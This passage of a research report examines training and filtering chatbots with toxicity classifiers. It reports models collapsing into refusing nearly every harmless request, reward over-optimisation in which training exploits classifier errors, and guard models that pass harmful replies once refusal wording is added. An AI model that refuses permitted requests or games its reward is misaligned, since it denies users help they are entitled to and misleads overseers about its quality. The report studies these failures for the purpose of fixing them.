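which approaches 1 as β shrinks. For the three replies with their original scores, the two kinds of reward have these targets:

| β | 1 − score: insult | 1 − score: refusal | 1 − score: constructive | Pass/fail: insult | Pass/fail: refusal | Pass/fail: constructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 39.4% | 49.7% | 8.4% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| 0.3 | 2.1% | 59.1% | 38.8% | 0.9% | 37.2% | 61.9% |
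| 0.1 | 0.01% | 90.8% | 9.2% | 0.001% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Lowering β with the graded reward removes the insults and then most of the constructive answers too. With the pass/fail reward, lowering β makes the model's distribution approach the one that output filtering produces, which Dymetman calls the "filtered model".

The right β depends on how often the chatbot's drafts fail. To make 99% of replies pass, a developer would need a β of about 0.31 in this example, where 20% of drafts fail, but about 1.4 for a chatbot whose drafts fail only 2% of the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the target pass rate first and calculating β from it.

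### Why the guard-only chatbot refused so much

The Qwen team trained a chatbot with a pass/fail reward based only on the guard model, and the trained chatbot refused almost everything. Filtering the original chatbot's replies would probably have led to far fewer refusals. When the original chatbot replied without written reasoning, WildGuard counted 64.7% of its replies as safe and 12.9% as refusals. If all the refusals were safe, about 20% of the replies left after filtering would be refusals, or 27% using the stricter judge's safety rate. These estimates are rough, because some messages may have had hardly any safe replies except refusals, but they are far below the 96.6% refusal rate after training.

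The Qwen team had warned that rewarding safety alone might lead to blanket refusals, but its experiment didn't isolate the cause. The following explanation is inferred from theory.

If the KL penalty is weak or absent, the objective gives the filtered model little or no advantage. Dymetman points out that without a penalty, every distribution that always passes the classifier is equally good. A chatbot that refuses every request then earns the same reward as one that finds a safe and useful answer each time.

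Refusals are also more likely to pass the guard's check. A chatbot cannot control its wording perfectly, so some of its careful answers will fail, while almost every refusal will pass. Refusals then get an above-average reward, and training makes them more frequent. Once all eight replies to a message are refusals, their rewards are equal, and only the KL penalty can make the chatbot refuse less. The TARS experiment fits this explanation, since its model also began refusing harmless requests when trained on safety alone with a very small KL coefficient.

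A small KL penalty does not necessarily prevent the problem. Dymetman showed this with a toy model that wrote three-symbol sequences using a set of three symbols. A sequence passed if its first and last symbols matched, which was true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The trained model chose each symbol based only on the previous one, so it could not represent the filtered model exactly. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeated a single symbol, whereas the filtered model would have given about half of its probability to the other six passing sequences. At β = 0.1, the trained model gave 97% to just one sequence.

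A more flexible model also collapsed when trained with a small β from the start, even though it could represent the filtered model. Starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse considerably. A real chatbot could collapse into refusals instead of repeated symbols, because refusals are easy to produce and always pass the classifier.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which reduces the advantage an outcome gets from being common. A developer applying this to refusals would need a way to recognise them, which Qwen's hybrid reward also requires.

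### Over-optimising the reward

The worked example assumed fixed scores for three known replies. In real training, the chatbot's replies change and may shift towards texts that the classifier scores incorrectly. The reward then keeps rising while the quality the developer wanted falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of optimising against an imperfect reward model. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters and supplied the "true" scores. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and then optimised chatbots against the imitations. As optimisation continued, the true score first rose and then fell.

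If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, these formulas fit the true score:

- best of n replies: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at log d = a/b − 1. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

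Random error explains part of this. Suppose a classifier's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. When training selects replies for high scores, half of the apparent improvement is noise. The true score would then rise more slowly than the reward, but it would not fall. It would fall only if the classifier made systematic errors on the unusual texts that training favours.

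Over-optimisation also affects output filtering, because choosing the highest-scoring of n replies can select one that the classifier has scored too highly. DPO has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality.

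In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Chatbots trained with and without it had the same true score at the same distance from the original, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings. The result does not contradict the case for using the penalty to prevent collapse, which Korbak and colleagues treat as a separate problem that would occur even with a perfect reward.

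More data allows further optimisation, but the gains grow slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true scores and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 25%. A developer should therefore let K grow no faster than log M, because going further risks fitting the classifier's errors.

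All these studies used rewards for general preference. A toxicity classifier measures something narrower, so its peak may come earlier or later. BlenderBot's stock request for an explanation appeared after 10 to 20 rounds of training, which suggests that the peak can come early.

### False positives after detoxification

The best evidence that a toxicity score loses its meaning comes from human ratings that Welbl and colleagues collected. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model. After strong detoxification, most of the high-scoring texts were false positives. Among texts that scored above 0.75, the share that raters considered toxic fell as detoxification became stronger, and fell further when the team combined methods.

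This pattern follows from arithmetic. In the earlier example of 10,000 railway replies, 200 were toxic and the classifier's precision was 62%. If training reduces the number of toxic replies to 10, the same classifier flags 8 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so its precision drops to 7%.

An output filter that stays on after reinforcement learning against the classifier will mostly block harmless replies. If training continues, most of the replies that get a poor reward will also be harmless, and the chatbot will learn to avoid the topics or words they share. This harms some social groups more than others.

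Human ratings in the same study confirm the detoxification, since average toxicity as rated by people fell along with the average Perspective score. The last part of the improvement is doubtful, though, and Welbl and colleagues question whether lowering the automatic scores further would make the text any less toxic to people.

The usual measures of text quality can fail to show the damage. Welbl and colleagues proved that a filter that always accepts at least a share ε of replies raises the language model's average loss per token by at most −(ln ε)/n for a text of n tokens. For a 100-token text and a filter that accepts only 1% of replies, the limit is 0.046, compared with a typical loss of about 2.4. A filter could therefore block nearly every reply on some topic while the loss, and with it the perplexity, barely changed.

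### Guards that mistake refusal wording for safety

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested nine guard models and found that many systematically treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, even when the rest of the reply is harmful. When they added such wording to harmful replies, seven of the guards reversed a correct verdict for an average of 16.4% of the replies.

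The training data is probably the cause. In WildGuardMix, a public data set for training guards, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labelled "harmless", so training on it doesn't teach a guard that a reply can both refuse and do harm. WildGuard, which was trained on this set, was among the most affected guards. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe replies, including explanations and offers of other help, were much less affected. The guards also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove the cause.

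With an output filter, the weakness matters only when the chatbot writes such a mixed reply, either by chance or because a user provokes it. If the same guard supplied the reward in training, these replies would earn the full reward, so training could make them more common. The weakness may also have added to the advantage of plain refusals in the guard-only experiment. Feng and colleagues found it in two sizes of Qwen3Guard, where it was milder than in WildGuard, but not in the size that supplied the reward in that experiment.

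The weakness could also distort evaluations. In the Qwen team's rollback experiment, the chatbot apologised partway through its replies, and WildGuard rated them more favourably than the other judge did. But WildGuard also gave the more favourable ratings to the chatbot trained with the hybrid reward, whose replies had no inserted apologies, so the apologies may not explain the gap.

### Training that tolerates a biased classifier

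A classifier can be useful for training even if it misses many toxic texts. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers train a chatbot on conversations from an untrusted source. The researchers mixed toxic exchanges with harmless ones and used a classifier to find the toxic ones. They compared removing the flagged exchanges with replacing their toxic replies, either with a canned reply or with a considerate one that another model wrote for the context.

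With Llama 2 as the chatbot and openly offensive exchanges making up 30% of the data, 50.8% of its replies to toxic messages were toxic. After training on harmless data alone, the figure was 8.8%. The table shows the effect of each treatment:

| Classifier | Flagged exchanges removed | Replaced with a canned reply | Replaced with a considerate reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, asked whether continuing is safe | 28.2% | 0.9% | 7.1% |
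| Perspective | 29.0% | 1.9% | 14.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 38.0% | 7.3% | 27.5% |

When flagged exchanges were removed, the chatbot still learned from the toxic ones that the classifier had missed. Replacing the flagged replies worked better because it also showed the chatbot how to answer a hostile message. The team then added DPO, with the replacement as the preferred reply and the toxic original as the rejected one. This brought toxicity below the level for harmless data in every test on Llama 2 except the one that combined OpenAI's classifier with considerate replies, where it fell from 27.5% to 15.4%. The full method still worked when the classifier's recall for one kind of toxicity was as much as 85% lower.

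The figures probably understate the toxicity that remained, because the classifier that measured it caught only about 60% of toxic replies in the team's own tests. The team measured the chatbot's quality only in harmless conversations, so a chatbot that gave every hostile user the same canned reply would have scored very well.

Optimus probably tolerates misses better than false positives. If the classifier flags a harmless exchange, DPO teaches the chatbot to prefer the replacement to a good reply. In that case, the considerate replacements would do less harm than the canned ones, although they removed less toxicity.

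### Limiting the damage

Combining classifiers helps if they make different errors, but the developer has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose two classifiers each have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, with independent errors. Rejecting a reply that either one flags raises recall to 96% and the false positive rate to 2%. Rejecting only replies that both flag lowers recall to 64% and the false positive rate to 0.01%. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles and pessimistic adjustments, which mark down uncertain rewards, among the known remedies for over-optimisation. With toxicity, pessimistic adjustments tend to mark down constructive answers about sensitive subjects, because classifiers often disagree on them.

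A developer can also stop rewarding small differences in score between harmless replies. TARS does this for scores below 0.1, though in the worked example the cut-off would have to be above 0.30 to give the constructive answer the full reward. A higher cut-off also gives the full reward to more of the veiled insults, so it suits a classifier that rarely misses them.

Early stopping requires ratings that aren't used in the reward. The developer can save copies of the chatbot during training and have a separate classifier and a few people rate replies from each copy. When the reward rises but the other ratings don't, further training is probably fitting the reward classifier's errors. The developer should also measure usefulness and count refusals, since a second toxicity classifier would also give a blanket refusal a nearly perfect score.

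Relabelling corrects the classifier itself. People rate replies that the chatbot writes late in training, especially those with high toxicity scores and those that have become much more common, and the developer retrains the classifier on these ratings. The developer needs new examples, since Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons gave no better true score than one, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Feng and colleagues reduced the refusal error without retraining, by switching off between 0.7% and 8.6% of each guard's internal components. This lowered the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% and hardly changed the guards' average accuracy on ordinary replies.

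## Effects on speech by and about minority groups

Toxicity classifiers tend to produce more false positives for text that mentions minority groups and for text in African-American English. A chatbot trained or filtered with such a classifier can serve these groups worse than others, or avoid talking about them.

### How classifiers learn the association

Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the training data in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). (They are a different team from the Facebook researchers who tested BlenderBot.) People direct a lot of abuse at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones. A classifier can then treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity, as Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018.

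Suppose that 8% of all training comments are toxic, but 30% of those containing the word "Muslim" are. If a sentence containing the word offers few other clues, a classifier lowers its training loss by scoring it near 0.30. A railway chatbot's reply telling Muslim passengers where to find the prayer room may therefore score well above one telling passengers where to find the waiting room.

The raters also introduce bias, because many don't know African-American English and mistake it for rudeness. A 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told raters a tweet's likely dialect, the raters were significantly less likely to label it offensive.

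Welbl and colleagues found the same tendency in Perspective, which gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 27.9% of tweets in African-American English and 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English (language typical of white Americans). The two sets of tweets covered different topics, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in toxicity.

### Four methods tested on GPT-2

Xu and colleagues tested what happens when such a classifier, or the data behind it, steers a language model. They applied four methods to a mid-sized GPT-2, none of them reinforcement learning:

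- DAPT trains the model further on harmless comments.
- PPLM uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes.
- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on the toxicity data.
- Output filtering draws ten continuations and keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score.

The researchers first measured perplexity on existing harmless tweets, to see how well each altered model could still predict ordinary language. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. As the researchers increased the strength of GeDi, that ratio rose to almost 400. At that point the model can practically no longer predict the dialect, though readers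 would not find its replies 400 times worse.

This test could not cover output filtering, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Crowdworkers therefore compared continuations from all four methods with those of the original GPT-2. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity, but quality was lower for prompts in African-American English on all three measures: keeping to the topic, fluency and matching the prompt's style. The loss was greatest for topic, and it affected the output filter too. The filter keeps the draft with the lowest toxicity score out of ten, which probably favours drafts that abandon the dialect and the writer's topic.

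### Filtered training data and filtered output

Welbl and colleagues found similar biases in the models they had retrained on cleaned data, using loss, the logarithm of perplexity, as their measure. Before cleaning, the loss on Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors was almost identical, at 3.414 and 3.412. Afterwards it was higher for actresses. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had started with the lowest loss of any ethnic group, but their loss rose the most. Loss also rose more for African-American English than for white-aligned English, although it had already been higher, at 5.53 compared with 4.77.

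The classifier's bias also became more visible in the text it still flagged. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the original model to 30.2% for the model with the most strictly cleaned training data. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The usual rise in false positives after detoxification explains part of these increases. However, when one of the researchers read 50 continuations, 32% seemed to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

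All these results come from filtering the training data. With the output filter, which kept the best of four drafts, the loss rose by only 0.09 to 0.13, and by similar amounts for every group. These small increases offer little reassurance, because Welbl and colleagues proved that the increase is limited to −ln(ε)/n per token, so this kind of damage can hardly show up in the loss.

The proof is short. If the filter lets a flagged text through with a small probability ε, the filtered probability of a text y is

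p′(y) = p(y) · c(y) / Z

where c(y) is ε for flagged texts and 1 for all others, and Z, the average acceptance rate, is at most 1. Therefore p′(y) is at least ε · p(y), and taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives the limit. If a filter rejected nine in ten texts about Muslims, the loss on a 100-token text about them would rise by at most 2.303/100, or 0.023. The filter imposes its penalty once per text, while the measurement spreads it over all the tokens. Conversely, an increase of 0.09 on a 100-token text is large enough for that text to have become about 8,000 times less likely, since e⁹ is roughly 8,100. A developer who wants to know whether a filter suppresses a topic should count how many harmless replies on that topic it rejects.

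### Current guard models

Newer guards can use context, but they still react strongly to individual words. Sabadin and colleagues tested several open systems in eleven languages, using sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult. They mentioned minorities, quoted hate in order to reject it, or used swear words without attacking anyone. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swear words. The table shows results for five of the languages, in percent:

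| Language | Toxicity classifier: harmless flagged | Toxicity classifier: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.8 | 42.1 | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| Spanish | 55.7 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 9.3 | 63.5 | 4.3 |
| French | 41.9 | 54.3 | 30.3 | 12.1 | 63.0 | 5.0 |
| Arabic | 43.9 | 51.7 | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
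| Hindi in Latin script | 57.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard produces the fewest false positives in Hindi, but only because it detects so little hate in that language. PolyGuard, which was trained for 17 languages, flags more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language and also misses an unusual amount of Arabic hate. Larger guards performed better in nine of the languages, but barely improved in Arabic and Hindi.

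The false positive rates would be much lower on ordinary traffic. The guards were also used outside their intended task, since they normally classify requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. The researchers have a commercial interest, because their company develops detectors based on behaviour instead of vocabulary.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in friendship or pride, are even harder to classify. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested guard models and general models on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs and had been rated by members of the affected groups. The models' agreement with the majority of raters ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black communities. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every hostile one, so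 it apparently responded to the word alone. Slang can cause the same problem. *SLAyiNG* (2025) reports that two older classifiers rated some harmless queer slang as toxic as the reclaimed slurs.

A chatbot belongs to none of these groups, and Welbl and colleagues argue that it should not use reclaimed slurs. The greater risk is to users who write them. A filter on incoming messages may block their messages, and a guard that checks the whole conversation may reject a polite answer because of the message before it, a form of leakage that was very common in WildGuard.

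Dialect can also make a filter too lenient. For *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 translate prompts for image generators into five English dialects, but no native speakers checked the translations. One open filter flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African-American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. Random typing errors that changed the prompts by a similar amount had almost no effect on these rates, so the filter was responding to the dialects themselves. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught 30.0% of toxic prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African-American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

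### Bias in rewards

The most relevant recent evidence on reinforcement learning concerns the models that supply rewards. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models trained on general human preferences. When the researchers translated prompts and replies into African-American English using a set of rules, the models' accuracy in picking the better reply fell by 4 percentage points on average. All 17 also scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in the dialect, even when the prompt was in the dialect.

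A chatbot trained on these rewards would learn to answer in mainstream English. Some users may prefer that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African-American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because it means worse answers. The evidence that the models generally score the dialect lower is also weaker than it first appears, because on text that people had written, nine of the models scored African-American English higher and six scored mainstream English higher.

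Rewards for empathy may have a related flaw. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that emotion classifiers wrongly detected anger in African-American English more than twice as often as in general American English. A chatbot rewarded for calming people down could learn to soothe users who are not angry.

Safety training does not always widen differences between dialects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with a version without safeguards, and the version without safeguards simplified its answers to African-American English more than the ordinary model did.

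Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to remove bias from the reward before using it to train the language model. They trained their classifier to predict toxicity and, as separate tasks, which genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations a comment mentioned. They expected that a model able to recognise identity words would be less likely to mistake them for abuse. The extra tasks raised the classifier's F1 for toxicity from 0.77 to 0.89, although F1 measures overall performance, not fairness between groups.

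The team then trained a small GPT-2 with PPO and a KL penalty, and had it continue Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The probability of toxicity over 20 continuations fell from 0.447 to 0.018 for African Americans and from 0.374 to 0.018 for European Americans, which closed the gap between them. For Asian Americans it fell from 0.375 to 0.034. The perplexity of the continuations fell or hardly changed for most groups, but for religion it rose from 71 to 95.

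Faal and colleagues did not train a model with the ordinary reward, so nobody can tell how much the extra tasks contributed. They also did not test an output filter or African-American English. They measured perplexity on the model's own output, so their figures, unlike Xu's and Welbl's tests, don't show whether the model lost the ability to handle other text.

No published study appears to have compared the bias from reinforcement learning with the bias from output filtering on the same chatbot and classifier. In theory, reinforcement learning should do more harm because it also responds to score differences below the filter's threshold. To test this, researchers could send both versions of a chatbot the same requests in two dialects and about different groups, then count each version's refusals and useful answers.

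### Reducing the bias

More varied training data is the most direct remedy. In their study of image filters, Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier with different shares of dialect prompts, always using the same total number:

| Training data | Average gap in false positive rate between dialects and standard English |
|---|---|
| Standard English only | 11.5 points |
| 0.5% dialect | 5.2 points |
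| 0.5% dialect, sampled as often as standard English | 3.0 points |
| 0.5% dialect, sampled equally, with extra weight on the worst-served group | 2.9 points |
| 1% dialect | 0.1 points |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 0.0 points |

One percent of this training set was only about 40 prompts, but a developer would probably need more examples than this result suggests. The toxic and harmless prompts came from different collections, which made them easy to tell apart, and the same model translated both the training and test prompts. The results with 0.5% dialect also varied widely between training runs.

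If a guard takes its policy from the prompt, a developer can instead change the policy. When Chance and Chang added to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 for recognising such language rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, the guard gave lower scores to hostile uses as well as reclaimed ones. It had mostly become more lenient, much as if the developer had raised the threshold, so it was more likely to miss real abuse. Chance and Chang could not adjust Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard in this way.

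Developers can also recruit raters from the groups concerned, who are less likely to mistake a dialect for an insult. But such raters often disagree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had 21 people rate posts containing slurs against their own groups. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement, the raters' agreement was only 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 for the three slurs. Interviews suggested that personal history explained part of the disagreement. If half of a group's members would report a post and half would not, a classifier trained on their ratings should score it 0.5, and the developer still has to decide whose view to follow when setting the threshold.

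## Effects on refusals, usefulness and users

Suppose a traveller asks the railway chatbot how to report a passenger who called them a slur, quotes the slur, and gets the reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Training may have taught the chatbot to decline such messages, or an output filter may have replaced the chatbot's good answer with a canned reply. The traveller can't tell which happened, but the developer can by saving each draft before the filter checks it. The developer can then adjust the threshold or improve the classifier if the filter was wrong, or train the chatbot further if it was the one that refused.

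### Refusals learned in training

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of making a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model safer. The paper measures how often each version refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, averaged over three test sets, and how often each responded safely to harmful ones.

| Training | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
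|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR², without harmless requests in training | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR², with harmless requests in training | 22.3% | 96.1% |

SafeChain, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 teach the model to imitate examples of safe reasoning. SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o scoring the model's reasoning and its answer separately. Adding harmless requests to the training halved the refusals and lowered safety by three points, consistent with Kim and colleagues' findings for TARS. The added requests came from the same collection as one of the three test sets, but refusals also fell by half or more on the other two. The best-balanced model in the table still refused more than one harmless request in five.

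### Good answers blocked by a filter

The best measurements of wrongful refusals come from tests of FreoStream, a guard by Wang and colleagues that runs a second check before it stops a reply. The researchers paired different guards with two chatbots, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and sent them harmless messages on sensitive subjects from four test sets. GPT-5 then judged whether each message had been wrongly refused.

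| Guard | What it reads | Wrongly refused, GPT-4o | Wrongly refused, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | The user's message only | 26.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | The message and the full reply | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| Stream Qwen3Guard 0.6B | The reply as it arrives | 28.4% | 19.4% |
| Stream Qwen3Guard 8B | The reply as it arrives | 11.4% | 11.3% |
| FreoStream 0.6B | The reply as it arrives, with a second check | 7.2% | 9.4% |
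| FreoStream 0.6B, second check removed | The reply as it arrives | 28.7% | 20.9% |

The comparison doesn't include a chatbot without a guard, so the figures may include refusals by the chatbots themselves. For GPT-4o, these refusals can account for at most 7.2 points, because that is the lowest total in the table. If all the guards saw the same replies, the small streaming guard must have blocked good answers to at least another 21% of the messages.

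Guards make fewer of these mistakes when they have more text to judge. A message about overdoses looks alarming by itself, but the reply may explain how to prevent them. A streaming guard that stops at the word "overdose" doesn't reach that advice. FreoStream's second check compensates with a forecast, which it makes while the chatbot keeps writing. Nearly all of the improvement came from this check, and the share of successful attacks on GPT-4o rose only slightly, from 12.0% to 12.5%.

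All the test messages were chosen to be difficult, so a filter would block far fewer good answers in a railway chatbot's ordinary conversations. The good answers it did block would mostly be about subjects such as abuse, self-harm and discrimination, where a traveller may badly need a reply.

### Safe completions

Refusal training teaches a chatbot to decide whether to answer, and small differences in wording can change the decision. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 gave full technical details for igniting fireworks from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise. The model refused when the user asked for the same details more bluntly.

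The OpenAI team's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, judges the reply instead of the request. The chatbot first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h · s

where h is the reply's helpfulness and s its safety, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes serving the user's underlying goals by other means.

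Suppose the traveller asks for an abusive message to send to a ticket inspector. With invented scores, the abusive message might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a firm complaint without abuse, with h = 0.7 and s = 1, gets 0.7. Unlike Qwen's hybrid reward, the product does not always rank refusals above harmful replies, because a refusal with no helpfulness gets the same zero as a serious violation.

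To isolate the effect of the reward, the team trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, 14% of which concerned hate. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with an unclear purpose. On clearly malicious prompts, the two models were about equally safe overall, though the safe-completion model was safer on hate and slightly less safe on illegal activities. Its safe replies to these prompts also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3.

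Human reviewers confirmed the direction of the result on 2,000 prompts about illegal activities. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for refusal training, and found its reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. Its failures were also milder, with a third fewer replies rated clearly unsafe. The reviewers did not judge replies to prompts about hate, so the evidence on toxicity comes only from automatic graders.

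Later tests by others suggest that safe completions are still rare on some kinds of prompt. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that read images as well as text, reports that the GPT-5 family had the highest average safe-completion rate of any family tested, at only 7.9%. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers biology questions whose answers could be used for research or to cause harm. GPT-5.5 refused 87.2% of these outright and partly answered 6.8%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 27.2% and partly answered 21.3%. OpenAI may well be stricter about biology than about rudeness, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models handle a request for an insult.

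### How people rate refusals and partial answers

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five kinds of chatbot reply on 480 American participants. Each participant asked eight questions and rated the replies, giving 3,840 ratings. The questions sounded neutral, but each came with a motive for the participant to imagine having. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, was either compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people with. GPT-4o wrote the replies in advance. The table shows the average ratings implied by the study's regression, on scales from 1 to 7.

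| Reply | Satisfaction | Would use again | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a suggestion | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Bare refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

A partial answer reduced satisfaction less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Giving a reason also helped, but much less. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues, which similarly found that people consider brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that inform or redirect them.

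Partial answers in this study were deliberately vague and never indicated that anything was missing, yet participants rated them at least as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. A developer who optimised for these ratings could end up with a chatbot that withholds information without telling users. OpenAI's reward partly avoids this problem by giving credit for refusals that include a reason.

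The study is also better evidence about unnecessary refusals than about justified ones, because the questions were harmless. A chatbot should answer "How do vaccines work?", for example, whatever the user's motive. Zheng and colleagues conclude that participants with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals, but their design cannot support this. Half the participants had only their malicious questions refused and the other half only their well-meant ones, so the regression cannot separate the effect of the motive from that of the group. For bare refusals, adding up its coefficients gives satisfaction 0.7 points lower when the motive was good, which suggests the reverse of their conclusion. For partial answers, the motive made practically no difference.

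Chatbots seldom gave partial answers by default, and the usual training rewards may be one reason. When Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same kinds of reply, partial answers often came last. Several of these models ranked bare refusals first when the user's motive was malicious.

More recently, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repeated refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 Americans 18 questions with prepared answers, some correct and some false. Each group saw zero, two or four refusals among the replies, with or without a reason. Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 out of 5. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but only to 1.4 when there were four, which was not a statistically significant increase.

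Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. A reward based on satisfaction would therefore favour a confident guess over an honest refusal. But refusals did not lower the average rating of the system as a whole. Only people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated it lower when it refused, by 0.4 points.

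The refusals in this experiment expressed a lack of knowledge and did not imply that the user had asked for something improper. People may resent moral refusals more. Nahar and colleagues cite research by Pasch that found users gave substantially lower ratings to refusals on ethical grounds. Participants also had nothing at stake, unlike the traveller with a wrong ticket, who has to catch a train.

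### Retention on a live chat service

One older experiment measured what users did rather than what they said. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (not the team that developed Quark) ran it on Chai Research's app, where people chat with AI characters for entertainment. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023), they assigned separate groups of new users to five chatbots and counted how many came back after 30 days. All five were versions of a 6-billion-parameter model trained on fiction. Safety in the table is the average probability, according to a classifier from the Detoxify project, that a reply was harmless.

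| Chatbot | Safety | Retention compared with the first chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on fiction | 50.5% | – |
| Further trained on safer fiction | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on users' edits, unsafe ones removed | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Then trained on all users' edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Trained on all users' edits, with a filter | 62.2% | +34.5% |

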